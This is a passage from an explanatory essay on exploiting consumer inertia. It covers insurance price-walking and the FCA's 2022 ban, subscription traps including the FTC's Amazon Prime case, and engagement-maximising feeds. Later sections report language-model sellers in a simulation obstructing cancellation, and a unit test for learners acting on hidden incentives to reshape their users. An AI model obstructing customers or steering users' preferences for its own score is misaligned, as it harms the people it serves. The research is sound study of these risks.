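A stronger argument is that competition returned much of the money to customers. Home insurers collected an average premium of £231 and made £8 of underwriting profit on it, or £25 including add-ons, investment income and other sources. The FCA found no evidence of excessive profits. Frequent switchers did well, and 60% of those who tried to negotiate at renewal said they got a lower price for the same cover. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's banking model, competition for new customers likewise uses up the profits made from naive ones.

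But firms spent about £2.3 billion a year competing for new customers, and home insurers spent 29% of premiums this way. Competition also did not remove all the profit from high renewal prices. The five home insurers with the largest shares of customers paying high prices had the highest operating profit margins.

An insurer that stopped price-walking while its rivals continued would have had to charge more in the first year, and so would have tended to appear below them on comparison sites, which rank quotes by price. At least two firms still tested or launched alternatives. One promised that renewal prices would be at least as competitive as those for equivalent new customers, and the other fixed the price for three years.

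Insurers also pointed out that automatic renewal protects people who forget to renew, which matters particularly for motor insurance because driving uninsured is illegal. That is a good reason to offer automatic renewal, but it doesn't justify charging more for it.

Low first-year prices might also help poorer people afford cover. The FCA looked for evidence of this and found none, though it had detailed data only on people who already had insurance.

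In the survey, 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for someone who had stayed five years to pay more than a comparable new customer. But about 80% also thought it fair that people who shop around save money. These views conflict when higher renewal prices fund the savings.

### The 2022 rule

Since January 2022, an insurer may not charge a renewing customer more than it would charge the same person as a new customer. If it would quote Ben £220 as a new customer, it cannot charge him more than £220 to renew. The rule doesn't limit the price itself, so the insurer can charge him £260 if it would quote him £260 as a new customer.

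In 2019, the FCA also considered restricting the use of renewal predictions. A limit on the final price is harder to get around because it applies whatever information the insurer used. An insurer that finds a new proxy for inertia still can't use it to raise Ben's renewal price above his new-customer price.

A separate rule requires insurers to let customers cancel auto-renewal through at least the channels they could use to buy the policy. Other rules require firms to offer fair value and report pricing data. The FCA expected the pricing rule to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion in motor insurance. It predicted that fewer people would switch, new customers would pay more, renewing customers would pay less, and customers would be better off overall.

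### Why a ban could raise renewal prices

Hammond and colleagues examined these predictions with a causal game, a causal diagram with several decision-makers who respond to one another. Two insurers sell the same policy, which costs £206 to provide and is worth £296 to every customer. One insurer starts with 60% of customers and the other with 40%. In the model, 72% of customers are savvy and will switch if they save more than £38, the value of their time and effort, while the other 28% are inert and never switch. Each insurer knows which customers are already its own, but not which of them are inert.

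| Rules | Larger insurer's price | Smaller insurer's price | Average customer's gain from having cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | £206 new, £244 renewing | £206 new, £244 renewing | £52 |
| Ban | £288 for everyone | £250 for everyone | £23 |
| Ban, with no switching cost for savvy customers | £224 for everyone | £224 for everyone | £72 |

Without a ban, the insurers compete for each other's customers until the new-customer price falls to cost, £206. A savvy customer who leaves pays £206 and spends effort they value at £38, so their current insurer can charge up to £244 without losing them. It could charge £296 and keep only the inert customers, but its average profit per existing customer would be £25.20, compared with £38 at £244.

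Under the ban, an insurer that cuts its price to win new customers must also cut it for customers who would have stayed anyway. A simple calculation reproduces the resulting prices. If the smaller insurer charges its own 40% of customers £296, and they stay, it earns an average of £36 across all customers in the market. Undercutting the larger insurer to win its savvy customers would raise the smaller insurer's share to 83.2%, but would earn more than £36 only at a price of at least £250, so the smaller insurer has no reason to go lower. The larger insurer can therefore charge £288 before its savvy customers gain by leaving, and everyone who renews pays more than before.

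If savvy customers can switch without effort, the larger insurer can no longer keep them at a higher price. It could serve only its inert customers at £296, but they make up just 16.8% of the market and would bring in £15.12 when averaged over every customer in the market. Competing for every savvy customer earns more than that at any price from £224 upwards. Both insurers therefore charge £224, and renewing customers save £20 compared with the original £244.

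The model supports the FCA's predictions that a ban would reduce switching and raise new-customer prices. But in the model, a ban alone also raises renewal prices and leaves customers worse off on average. The exact figures deserve caution, because one insurer could still gain by changing its price. When the smaller insurer charges £250 and the larger charges £288, the larger insurer's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the smaller insurer would gain by cutting its price to £249, and if they leave, the larger one would gain by cutting its price to £287. The prices in the last row have a similar problem.

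Hammond and colleagues describe the model as highly simplified, with only two insurers, which have identical costs, and customers who are either completely inert or fully attentive. The 60/40 split is an assumption, and the share of savvy customers comes from people's own reports of how actively they searched. The insurers also set prices only once, so they have no future renewals to compete for. New customers therefore pay the full cost in the model, whereas real insurers often charged them less. The assumption of two firms matters particularly for the ban. Both insurers hold back from cutting prices because they would earn less from their existing customers, but a new competitor would have no existing customers and could profitably undercut them.

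### What happened after the ban

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined the rule's effects in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They used data from 2019 to early 2024 on roughly 10% of each firm's customers, covering 16 home and 13 motor insurance firms. They are economists at the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own policy, although an outside academic reviewed the work.

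| Average price | New customers, before | New customers, after | Existing customers, before | Existing customers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £176.64 | £222.36 | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor | £458.24 | £569.38 | £437.48 | £460.19 |

The gap between what new and existing customers paid for home insurance fell from £95.38 to £49.17, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers paid only 49p less. However, these averages are not adjusted for inflation or risk, and insurers' expected claims per home policy rose by 49% between the two periods. Existing customers therefore paid less relative to expected claims.

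In motor insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers widened, and the FCA counts that as a success too. New motor customers are riskier on average, so they should pay more. Before the ban they paid only £20.76 more than existing customers, because price-walking had offset most of the difference in risk. The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) cites an example from the original market study, in which new customers paid £285 and those who had stayed more than five years paid £370 for the same typical level of risk. After the ban, new motor customers paid £109.19 more than existing ones. In both markets, margins rose much less with tenure than before.

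### Did the ban lower prices overall?

Simple averages aren't enough to answer this, because repair costs and general inflation rose sharply after 2021. Chan and colleagues instead compared policies that the ban affected to different degrees. They sorted policies into about 15,000 groups by features such as insurer, sales channel and type of cover, so policies in the same group probably shared a pricing strategy. For each group, they estimated how much the margin rose with each year of tenure before the ban, controlling for factors such as the customer's age and location. They then checked whether prices after January 2022 rose less in groups with steep price-walking than in groups with little or none. Inflation should have affected both, so a difference would suggest that the ban had an effect. Finally, they multiplied their estimate of this difference by the average fall in price-walking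 to get the effect on a typical policy.

Chan and colleagues estimated that the ban lowered the average price of motor insurance by £6.63 a policy, a little over 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68p to £12.59. The estimated savings over ten years, at about 28 million policies a year, are between £163 million and £3.0 billion, with a central estimate of £1.6 billion. The range is wide partly because prices were unusually volatile during the period. The ten-year total assumes that the effect will last.

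The FCA acknowledges that its calculation treats the estimates of earlier price-walking as exact, which may make the interval too narrow. The lower end is only 68p above zero, so a modest correction could leave the motor result statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

For home insurance, the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on average prices. Chan and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been too small for their method to detect, or that weaker competition limited the response, since the ten largest firms held about 80% of the home market, compared with 65% in motor.

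The method has other weaknesses, which could push the result in either direction. Many firms changed their prices before January 2022, so the comparison may miss part of the ban's effect. But firms may also have made up for lost income by raising prices in groups where they had done little price-walking. That would make the other groups look cheaper by comparison and exaggerate the savings.

The comparison also can't detect a price change that affects every group equally. If the ban weakened competition across the whole market, as in Hammond and colleagues' game, the resulting price rise would look like inflation, so the evaluation can't rule out that outcome. The real reforms fell between the game's two versions of the ban, because they made auto-renewal easier to cancel but did not remove the effort of finding another insurer.

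The evaluation also doesn't show who gained and who lost, because its data describe policies and include little about the people who hold them. The customers who benefited could be vulnerable people who struggled to shop around or wealthy people who didn't bother. Some of those who lost their discounts may have been on low incomes.

### Why a price gap can remain

Existing home customers still pay £49.17 more than new ones on average, but differences between the two groups could explain this even if insurers have stopped price-walking. Existing customers may have larger homes or more cover. People who care most about price also tend to choose cheap policies and leave soon, so the customers who stay are more often those who chose a more expensive brand for other reasons.

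Suppose an insurer sells two policies at fixed prices of £200 and £260, with 100 new customers on each. If 50 customers renew the £200 policy and 90 renew the £260 policy, the average price is £230 for new customers and £238.57 for renewing customers, even though nobody's price has risen. If both policies cost the same to provide, the average margin also rises with tenure, although the insurer has complied with the rule.

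In some groups of policies, margins still rose the longer customers stayed, even after Chan and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and location. FCA supervisors investigated firms whose data showed this kind of pattern. They generally found either a legitimate explanation or a technical error, such as a system failing to update a customer's details. A few firms had misunderstood the rules, but supervisors found no evidence of deliberate evasion. These conclusions rely partly on the firms' explanations.

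Inertia remains common. The share of home policies set to renew automatically by default rose from 54% before the ban to 70% afterwards, and long-standing customers became less likely to leave. Chan and colleagues describe two ways an insurer might still profit from this. In *brand cycling*, the insurer launches a brand at a low price, waits until enough customers have joined, and then raises the price for everyone. New customers stop joining, but inattentive existing customers stay, and the insurer uses another cheap brand to attract new customers. In *tiered pricing*, the insurer renames its existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and sells new customers a cheaper "Bronze" version.

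With either strategy, a firm could charge inattentive customers more while keeping new and renewal prices equal for each product. Chan and colleagues report no confirmed cases, and say that supervisors have to judge each firm's strategy individually. They also cite figures from the comparison site Go.Compare showing that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the ban. Some insurers may have introduced these policies to get around the rule, but rising household costs would also have increased demand for cheaper cover during that period.

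## Subscription traps

A *subscription trap* is a recurring charge that is easy to start, often unknowingly, and hard to notice or stop. Insurers send a renewal notice every year, which gives customers a chance to reconsider, but a monthly subscription can run for years without one. Many forgotten subscriptions aren't traps, because the company did nothing to make people forget, even though it still collects the money.

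### What happens when the card expires

In billing records, a subscriber who has forgotten about a service looks the same as one who loves it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) addresses this problem by studying what happens when a subscriber's payment card expires or is lost. The subscriber usually has to give the company the new card's expiry date and security code before it can charge them again, so doing nothing that month ends the subscription. A card's expiry date has little to do with how much its owner likes a streaming service, so a jump in cancellations that month suggests that some subscribers had been paying only by default.

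The data come from a large American card network and run from August 2017 to December 2021. Einav and colleagues chose ten big services selling things like entertainment, security and newspapers. They cannot name the services under their data agreement. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions on cards that were 6, 12 or 18 months from replacement at sign-up.

The average service lost 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. The true jump is larger, because the exact date of each replacement is unknown and the drop spreads over both months. Losses rose at all ten services, from 1% to 15% a month at one but only from 3% to 5% at another.

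A general shift to other cards while people waited for their new one can't explain the pattern. Card use dipped from 44 transactions a month to 37, but it was back to 42 two months later. Purchases of groceries and petrol, which people don't buy by subscription, recovered fully. Some people may still have moved a particular subscription to another card.

### Two models of why people stay

To put a value on inertia, Einav and colleagues needed to estimate how long people would subscribe without it. They built two models. In both, v is what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price. It starts above zero and then drifts:

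vₜ = ρ × vₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ρ is how much of last month's value carries over and ε is a random shock.

In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about the subscription in a given month with probability λ, and cancels if v has fallen below zero. Subscribers always think about it when their payment card changes. The average estimate of λ is 0.18, so a typical subscriber reconsiders every five or six months. At the least-noticed service, subscribers reconsider about once every 22 months.

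In the switching-cost model, subscribers consider every month whether to keep the service, but acting takes an effort worth κ. In an ordinary month, they cancel only if v, the service's value to them minus its price, is below −κ. When their card changes, renewing takes the effort, so they stay only if v is above κ. Suppose κ is £5. Someone who values the service at £3 less than its price keeps paying until the card expires and then lets the subscription lapse. Someone who values it at £3 more than its price also lets it lapse, because gaining £3 isn't worth the effort of entering the new card details. If this model is right, some of the people who left when their card was replaced had been happy to pay.

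Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of renewals, with and without inertia.

| | Inattention model | Switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra revenue from inertia | 87% | 120% |
| Range across the ten services | 14% to 230% | 17% to 259% |
| Cut in extra revenue if subscribers must actively renew every six months | 45% | 48% |

Inertia therefore roughly doubles revenue on average. For the service at the top of the range, the inattention model implies that subscribers stay for 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if they were attentive.

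The design can't separate the two explanations. The two models fit equally well for half the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the other half. Einav and colleagues lean towards inattention, but they call the evidence circumstantial.

The estimates also hold prices and the initial pool of subscribers fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some people foresee their own inertia. A service that gave up automatic renewal might attract some of them. The simulation also assumes that nobody who leaves returns, although about a fifth did within the period studied. For both reasons, the real gain from inertia is probably smaller than the estimate. But some companies receive new card details automatically, so not everyone had to choose whether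 to keep subscribing when their card was replaced. If only half did, the inattention model implies that inertia triples revenue.

Some of the extra money probably comes from vulnerable people. About 1.4% of the cardholders had taken a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that the study treats as a sign of low financial sophistication. In the inattention model, inertia raised revenue from them by an average of 227%, though the figure varied widely between services. Neighbourhood demographics made no meaningful difference.

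The study measures how much inertia is worth, but it has no data on the services' cancellation pages or experiments, so it can't show whether any of the ten companies tried to increase inertia.

### What a reminder costs

Suppose a company charges £10 a month and loses 2% of its subscribers each month. A subscriber stays for 1 / 0.02 = 50 months on average and pays about £500 in total. The company then emails its subscribers to remind them that they are still subscribed and ask whether they want to continue. That month, 8% cancel instead of the usual 2%. Each of the six extra cancellations per hundred subscribers loses the company about £500 in expected payments, so the email costs it about £30 per subscriber.

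With 500 subscribers in each group, an A/B test would easily detect the difference in cancellations, which would be more than four times its standard error. An optimiser that maximises long-run revenue therefore ends up sending no reminder. This happens without anyone having to write a misleading sentence or hide a button, and the experiment log records only that a reminder performed worse in a test.

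The time horizon also matters. In the first month the company loses just 60p per subscriber, so a team that looks only at that month's revenue might keep the reminder if it brought in a little extra business, whereas one that correctly estimates lifetime value would drop it.

If the company can see who uses the service, it can increase its profit further. Suppose that a fifth of subscribers have stopped using it, that the email makes 32% of them cancel, and that it has no effect on anyone else. The average is still 8%, but the email costs the company £150 for each dormant subscriber and nothing for each active one. If emailing active users has even a slight benefit for the company, the most profitable policy is to send reminders only to them, even though they don't need reminding. To detect this, an auditor would have to check who receives the reminders, not just whether the company sends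 them.

Contacting customers can make them more likely to leave. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a field experiment in which a phone company tried to retain some of its customers by encouraging them to move to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of them left, compared with 6% of the customers it didn't contact. As with the "sleeping dogs" in Dutch car insurance, the message seems to have prompted people to think about an arrangement they had been leaving alone.

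Companies usually contact the customers who are most likely to leave. Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) concludes from two further field experiments that they do better if they choose whom to contact by predicting how each customer will respond. This can save customers from pointless offers, but the same prediction also identifies people who would cancel if reminded that they were paying.

### Amazon Prime

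Amazon's membership scheme, Prime, is a rare case in which outsiders have seen a company's internal discussion of such tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in 2023, and most of the detail comes from its *Amended Complaint* (2023), which is one side's account. The complaint quotes many internal documents, but redactions hide nearly all the figures, including how far sign-ups fell.

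Amazon typically offered customers Prime at checkout. On one version of the page, a large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and clicking it enrolled them in Prime. To decline, they had to find a less prominent link. The FTC alleged that many people clicked the button believing they were only choosing a delivery option, and that Amazon had known this for years. Amazon judged its Prime division by the number of subscribers and a separate design group partly by how many "customer frustrations" it removed, so the two groups had reason to disagree about the button.

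According to the FTC, Amazon tested clearer wording on a small share of American customers in 2018. The button became "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the link to decline became "No Thanks", and the page stated the price and automatic renewal outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division ended the project. The design group took the problem to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, in June 2019. He told the Prime division to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups".

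In September 2020 Amazon launched a clearer page across the United States, with a proper button for declining and a visible price. Subscriptions fell again. By November Prime was clearly going to miss its financial targets, and in December executives decided to return to the old page. Amazon agreed to further changes in May 2021, less than two months after the FTC formally demanded information about enrolment and cancellation.

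The FTC says in its summary that Amazon tried clearer enrolment four times between 2018 and 2021, and that each time it lost subscriptions and reversed the changes. The FTC's detailed account supports this for 2018 and 2020. In 2019, however, executives discussed changes and rejected them, and in 2021 some changes went ahead.

A fall in sign-ups doesn't prove that the missing customers would have joined by accident. "Free shipping" may also be a better sales pitch than "free trial", so some people who would gladly have paid for Prime may not have signed up. The FTC alleged that Amazon had more direct evidence of accidental sign-ups, including surveys in which people who cancelled said they had never meant to join, and an internal estimate of how many subscribers didn't know they had Prime.

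Leaving was harder than joining. Amazon called its online cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war. Cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks. A button marked "End Membership" led to three more pages offering benefits, discounts and a pause. These pages also offered a reminder before the next charge, but choosing it took subscribers out of the process without cancelling their membership. The FTC alleged that Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented.

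That number doesn't show whether people changed their minds or gave up, but the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) mentions evidence that helps distinguish the two. Many people who entered Iliad and didn't finish used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Those who failed to cancel also hadn't clicked a button to keep their membership, which someone persuaded by the offers might have done. The judge said a jury could weigh this evidence but made no finding on it.

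### Amazon's defence and the settlement

Amazon and its executives denied the allegations. The executives testified that they worked constantly to improve the experience and didn't believe the pages were deceptive, and several employees said that only a small number of people had joined by accident. Amazon's experts presented evidence that customers could find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and that other digital services used similar processes. Amazon also pointed out that people could cancel by phone, email or online chat, but the FTC replied that hardly anyone used those methods.

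The main law in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. For subscriptions that continue unless the customer objects, it requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. On 17 September 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that Amazon had broken this law by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. The court left a jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. It also ruled that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon that the FTC proved.

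The trial opened on 22 September, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), and Amazon and the FTC settled that month. The FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million affected customers. The defendants neither admit nor deny the allegations in the *Stipulated Final Order* of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington. The court's finding about billing details stands, but no jury decided whether Amazon had tricked customers into joining or obstructed those who tried to leave.

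At the brief trial, a former Amazon employee testified that the company had made Prime's marketing clearer in response to the FTC's scrutiny (Yuan, 2025, *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*). One of the FTC's trial lawyers also repeated the claim that sign-ups dropped whenever Amazon stopped the disputed practices, and that Amazon then quickly resumed them. The law firm Katten, which reports this in *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement*, considered the sign-up allegations insubstantial and the evidence on cancellation far more compelling. The reversals seem fairly well established, since the FTC could cite dated memos and meetings. The public does not know how many of the lost sign-ups were accidental.

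The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, full disclosure of its terms, and cancellation through the same medium the customer used to sign up. These requirements last for ten years, according to the law firm Proskauer in *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule*.

Other American companies are subject to ROSCA but not to these terms. The FTC wrote a more detailed "click to cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. In January 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani ordered the city's consumer agency to act against subscription traps. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for regular reminders, cooling-off periods and easy cancellation, but in 2025 the government delayed these duties until autumn 2026 at the earliest. The reminder duty is meant to require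 messages like the £30 email, which a company has little reason to send voluntarily.

### How a series of tests can build a trap

The FTC alleged that Amazon designed Iliad to be a labyrinth. A company could also end up with something similar without anyone designing the whole. Suppose subscribers to the £10 service can cancel with one click. One team tests a page that lists the benefits people will lose, and cancellations fall by a tenth. Another team adds a discount offer, with the same result. Over two years, teams add an option to pause, an offer of a reminder, a warning about unused credits and a final confirmation, and each cuts cancellations by another tenth. Monthly cancellations are now 1.06%, and a subscriber is worth £941 instead of £500.

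Each change has a respectable reason; some people want a discount or a pause, for example. But a subscriber who just wants to leave now faces six obstacles, and no test compared all six with the original button. If someone proposes going back to one click, the company will test that against the current process. The one-click version will lose badly under the same rule that added the obstacles one at a time, so the obstacles will stay.

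Amazon staff described a similar problem at the sign-up stage, according to the FTC. A 2020 memo called the company's approach "short sighted" because experiments focused on sign-ups and paid members. The experiments also used the existing page as the baseline, so any change that reduced accidental enrolment counted as a loss. Another memo said that projects to improve clarity kept falling below the cut-off when teams ranked their priorities, because they reduced membership.

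A rule that blocks any change that increases complaints wouldn't protect people who don't know they are paying, because they don't complain. The FTC alleged that Amazon could identify nearly everyone who had enrolled unintentionally and gave refunds only to those who noticed the charge and objected. Usage data, like the evidence about Iliad, would give a better warning.

Tests may have favoured Prime's unclear page at first, but according to the FTC, from 2018 onwards executives read memos explaining why it did better, and they kept it. On that account, Prime doesn't show selection working alone. One question in a 2021 memo was whether Amazon should make cancelling simpler for some customers "while taking others through a longer path", which would have been a form of targeting. The FTC didn't claim that Amazon adopted the idea. If software had run the tests and picked the winners automatically,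 there might have been no such memos to find.

### Assistants that cancel for the customer

Software could also work for the subscriber by noticing a charge and cancelling it. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tests how sellers might respond, using a simulated car rental market in which language models play the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The contract lasts only a day, but it includes a small version of a subscription trap, a preselected add-on of up to $12 that the company bills unless the renter cancels it online before a deadline. The company also charges up to $15 for refuelling unless the renter stops for petrol. The companies lose money on the daily rate, which is about $70 against costs of $80, and recover the loss through these charges, much like the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example.

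Without help, the simulated renters read the terms on about 83% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. They cancelled in time on 97% of rentals when an assistant could cancel for them, and on 93% when it could only give advice and set reminders. For these renters, a concrete plan worked nearly as well as handing over the task.

Huang and Xiao then gave assistants to half the renters in thirty markets. When the sellers had to keep their old prices and practices, assisted renters saved $13.70 a day. When the sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from assistants making sure that a car was booked, which spared forgetful renters a $120 taxi bill and had little to do with fees.

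In the language-model markets, renters without assistants spent only $0.40 a day more, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of $0.60 to a cost of $1.30. These renters pay the higher daily rate and are still likely to miss the deadline, and a simpler version of the market, with fixed rules in place of language models, had predicted a rise of $3.60 a day. One reason the rise was smaller is that the sellers also cut their fees, which helped everyone. The first ten markets showed a burden of $1.71, just distinguishable from zero, but the next twenty showed none, so a small burden is still possible.

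The sellers could also make cancelling harder, for example by requiring a phone call or adding a confusing series of confirmation pages. Requiring a phone call cut the assistants' success rate from 97% to 13%. A rule that lets people cancel the way they signed up would forbid this requirement for online sales. In the main experiment, however, only about one seller in eighteen, on average, obstructed cancellation at any given time.

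The sellers behaved differently when Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read the terms. About half the sellers then obstructed cancellation, and renters without assistants paid an estimated $5.60 a day more, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Huang and Xiao also tried keeping the original renters and changing only the language model that played the sellers. The new sellers never obstructed cancellation and charged no fees 87% of the time. A company that lets a language model make these decisions may therefore get quite different conduct depending on which model it picks.

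Huang and Xiao gave the sellers obstruction as an option, so the experiment can't show whether a model would come up with it unprompted. The renters in the main experiment were also unusually diligent readers. Huang and Xiao cite field studies in which between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers opened a software licence before agreeing to it. In that respect, real customers are much closer to the simple programs, which faced the most obstruction, than to those renters.

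## Engagement maximisation

Video and social media apps earn most of their money from advertising, so their optimisers usually raise engagement, measured in clicks, watch time or return visits. The app predicts what the viewer will do with each video it could show next, combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring video first. Suppose the score is the expected viewing time in seconds plus 100 times the chance of a like. A video with 20 expected seconds and a 10% chance of a like scores 30, so it ranks below one with 35 expected seconds and a 2% chance, which scores 37. A system that also rewards return visits, like Kuaishou's, credits earlier videos when the viewer opens the app again.

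On a feed, passivity means continuing to scroll or letting autoplay start the next video. Neither requires a decision to stay. Stopping takes effort, as leaving an insurer does for a policyholder, but the chance to stop comes every few seconds instead of once a year. An extra half hour counts as engagement whether the viewer wanted it or merely failed to put the phone down.

### A user with two sets of preferences

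In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a considered self that thinks ahead. They treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. They also assume that the platform only wants to make users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users' behaviour, not from greed.

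The considered self decides whether to open the app. Each item is worth v on average to that self, but takes time that would be worth W if spent on something else. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the person can't always leave, because with probability p an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

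A session therefore has a wanted part, with an average length of 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, with an average length of p/(1 − p). The expected length of a visit is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit to the user is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second formula gives a negative number, the user stays away and both T and S are zero. The platform can measure T but not S. The following invented example sets v to 1.5 and W to 1.

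| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two changes to a feed each raise the average visit from 10 items to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. An A/B test of session length can't distinguish them. With the harmful change, the user views four of the 14 items only because they failed to stop, and the working test for exploitation is meant to detect this kind of excess. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the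 feed with the highest engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is zero towards 2.5 as p approaches one. The user's net benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, at roughly 12 items per visit. An optimiser that maximises only engagement will continue past that point to about 24 items, where the net benefit is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to roughly 12 items per visit.

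In this model, the user is never worse off on average with the app than without it, because the considered self foresees the whole session before deciding whether to open the app. The user loses only in comparison with a better feed. People who underestimate how long they will stay could end up worse off than if they had never opened the app.

### Does use reveal preference?

The opposing view is that people's behaviour shows what they want. They know these apps well and open them every day, although they could delete them in seconds. Their survey answers may be less reliable, since someone who claims to want documentaries but watches comedy may just be giving a respectable answer. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that longer sessions would reasonably indicate happier users if the impulsive self played no role. They also note that people induced to give up social media in experiments did not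 seem less happy, and that some seemed happier.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for self-control problems in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American Android users in spring 2020. The experiment tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants received a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Over about twelve weeks, they used these apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day than participants without the tool, though nobody paid them to cut down. People whose use already matched their considered preferences would have little reason to restrict it in advance.

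Using a model fitted to the results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The remaining 69% is consistent with the revealed-preference view. The estimate depends on the model and on a sample recruited through online advertisements during the pandemic, when people were at home more than usual. It also covers everything that draws people to these apps, including messages from friends, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking.

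*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) reports a randomised audit of Twitter that looked at ranking alone. For each of about 800 users, the researchers collected the top tweets from the user's personalised feed and, at the same moment, the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about tweets from both sets, so the researchers could compare the algorithm's choices with a chronological feed for the same person.

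Among political tweets, 62% of those chosen by the engagement algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological set. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all tweets, but they did not prefer its selection of political tweets. The algorithm therefore seems to have matched users' preferences fairly well in general but badly on politics, where anger attracts replies and clicks.

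Milli and colleagues also explored ranking by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to approve of tweets from their own side. The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, not the effects of using either feed for months. It also did not cover how users felt about the time they spent, which they can regret even if they were content with every tweet.

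### Exploiting a tendency and creating one

In Kleinberg and colleagues' basic model, moreishness is a property of the content, and watching doesn't change the viewer. They contrast this with addiction, in which past consumption changes what a person will want later. A feed that keeps a tired viewer up until midnight exploits a weakness the viewer already had. If months of using the feed move someone's usual stopping time from ten to midnight, the feed has created a tendency that it can then exploit.

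To tell the two apart, an experimenter can give people different treatments for a while and then put everyone back on the same terms. Any difference that remains comes from a change in the people. For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the tracked apps, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, those participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore led to less use later, which suggests that using them more would lead to more use later. An optimiser with a horizon of several weeks could gain by building the habit, although the experiment doesn't show that any optimiser has done so.

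### A test for hidden incentives

A feed can raise its score by changing who its users are or what they like. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of change "auto-induced distributional shift". An incentive to cause it is *hidden* when the learning algorithm doesn't act on that incentive. Krueger's team designed a small *unit test*, a check on one isolated behaviour, to find out which training methods lead an algorithm to act on a hidden incentive.

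The test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own future. In each round, the learner can cooperate, which lowers its reward in that round but improves its starting position in the next, or defect. Its stated objective is to maximise reward in the current round only, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it fails, because it is influencing its future circumstances in a way that the objective doesn't call for. In a version for prediction systems with the same structure, the learner fails to the extent that its guess for the first target exceeds 0.5.

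Suppose cooperating loses a learner 1 point now and gains it 2 points in the next round. Over ten rounds, a learner that always cooperates scores 18 − 10 = 8 points, and one that always defects scores 0. Training on immediate rewards favours defecting, because the gain from cooperating arrives a round later. But suppose an outer loop trains several learners in parallel, compares their totals every ten rounds, and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. This loop favours the cooperator. The reward is unchanged and each learner is still trained only on the current round, but selection on ten-round totals has introduced a longer horizon.

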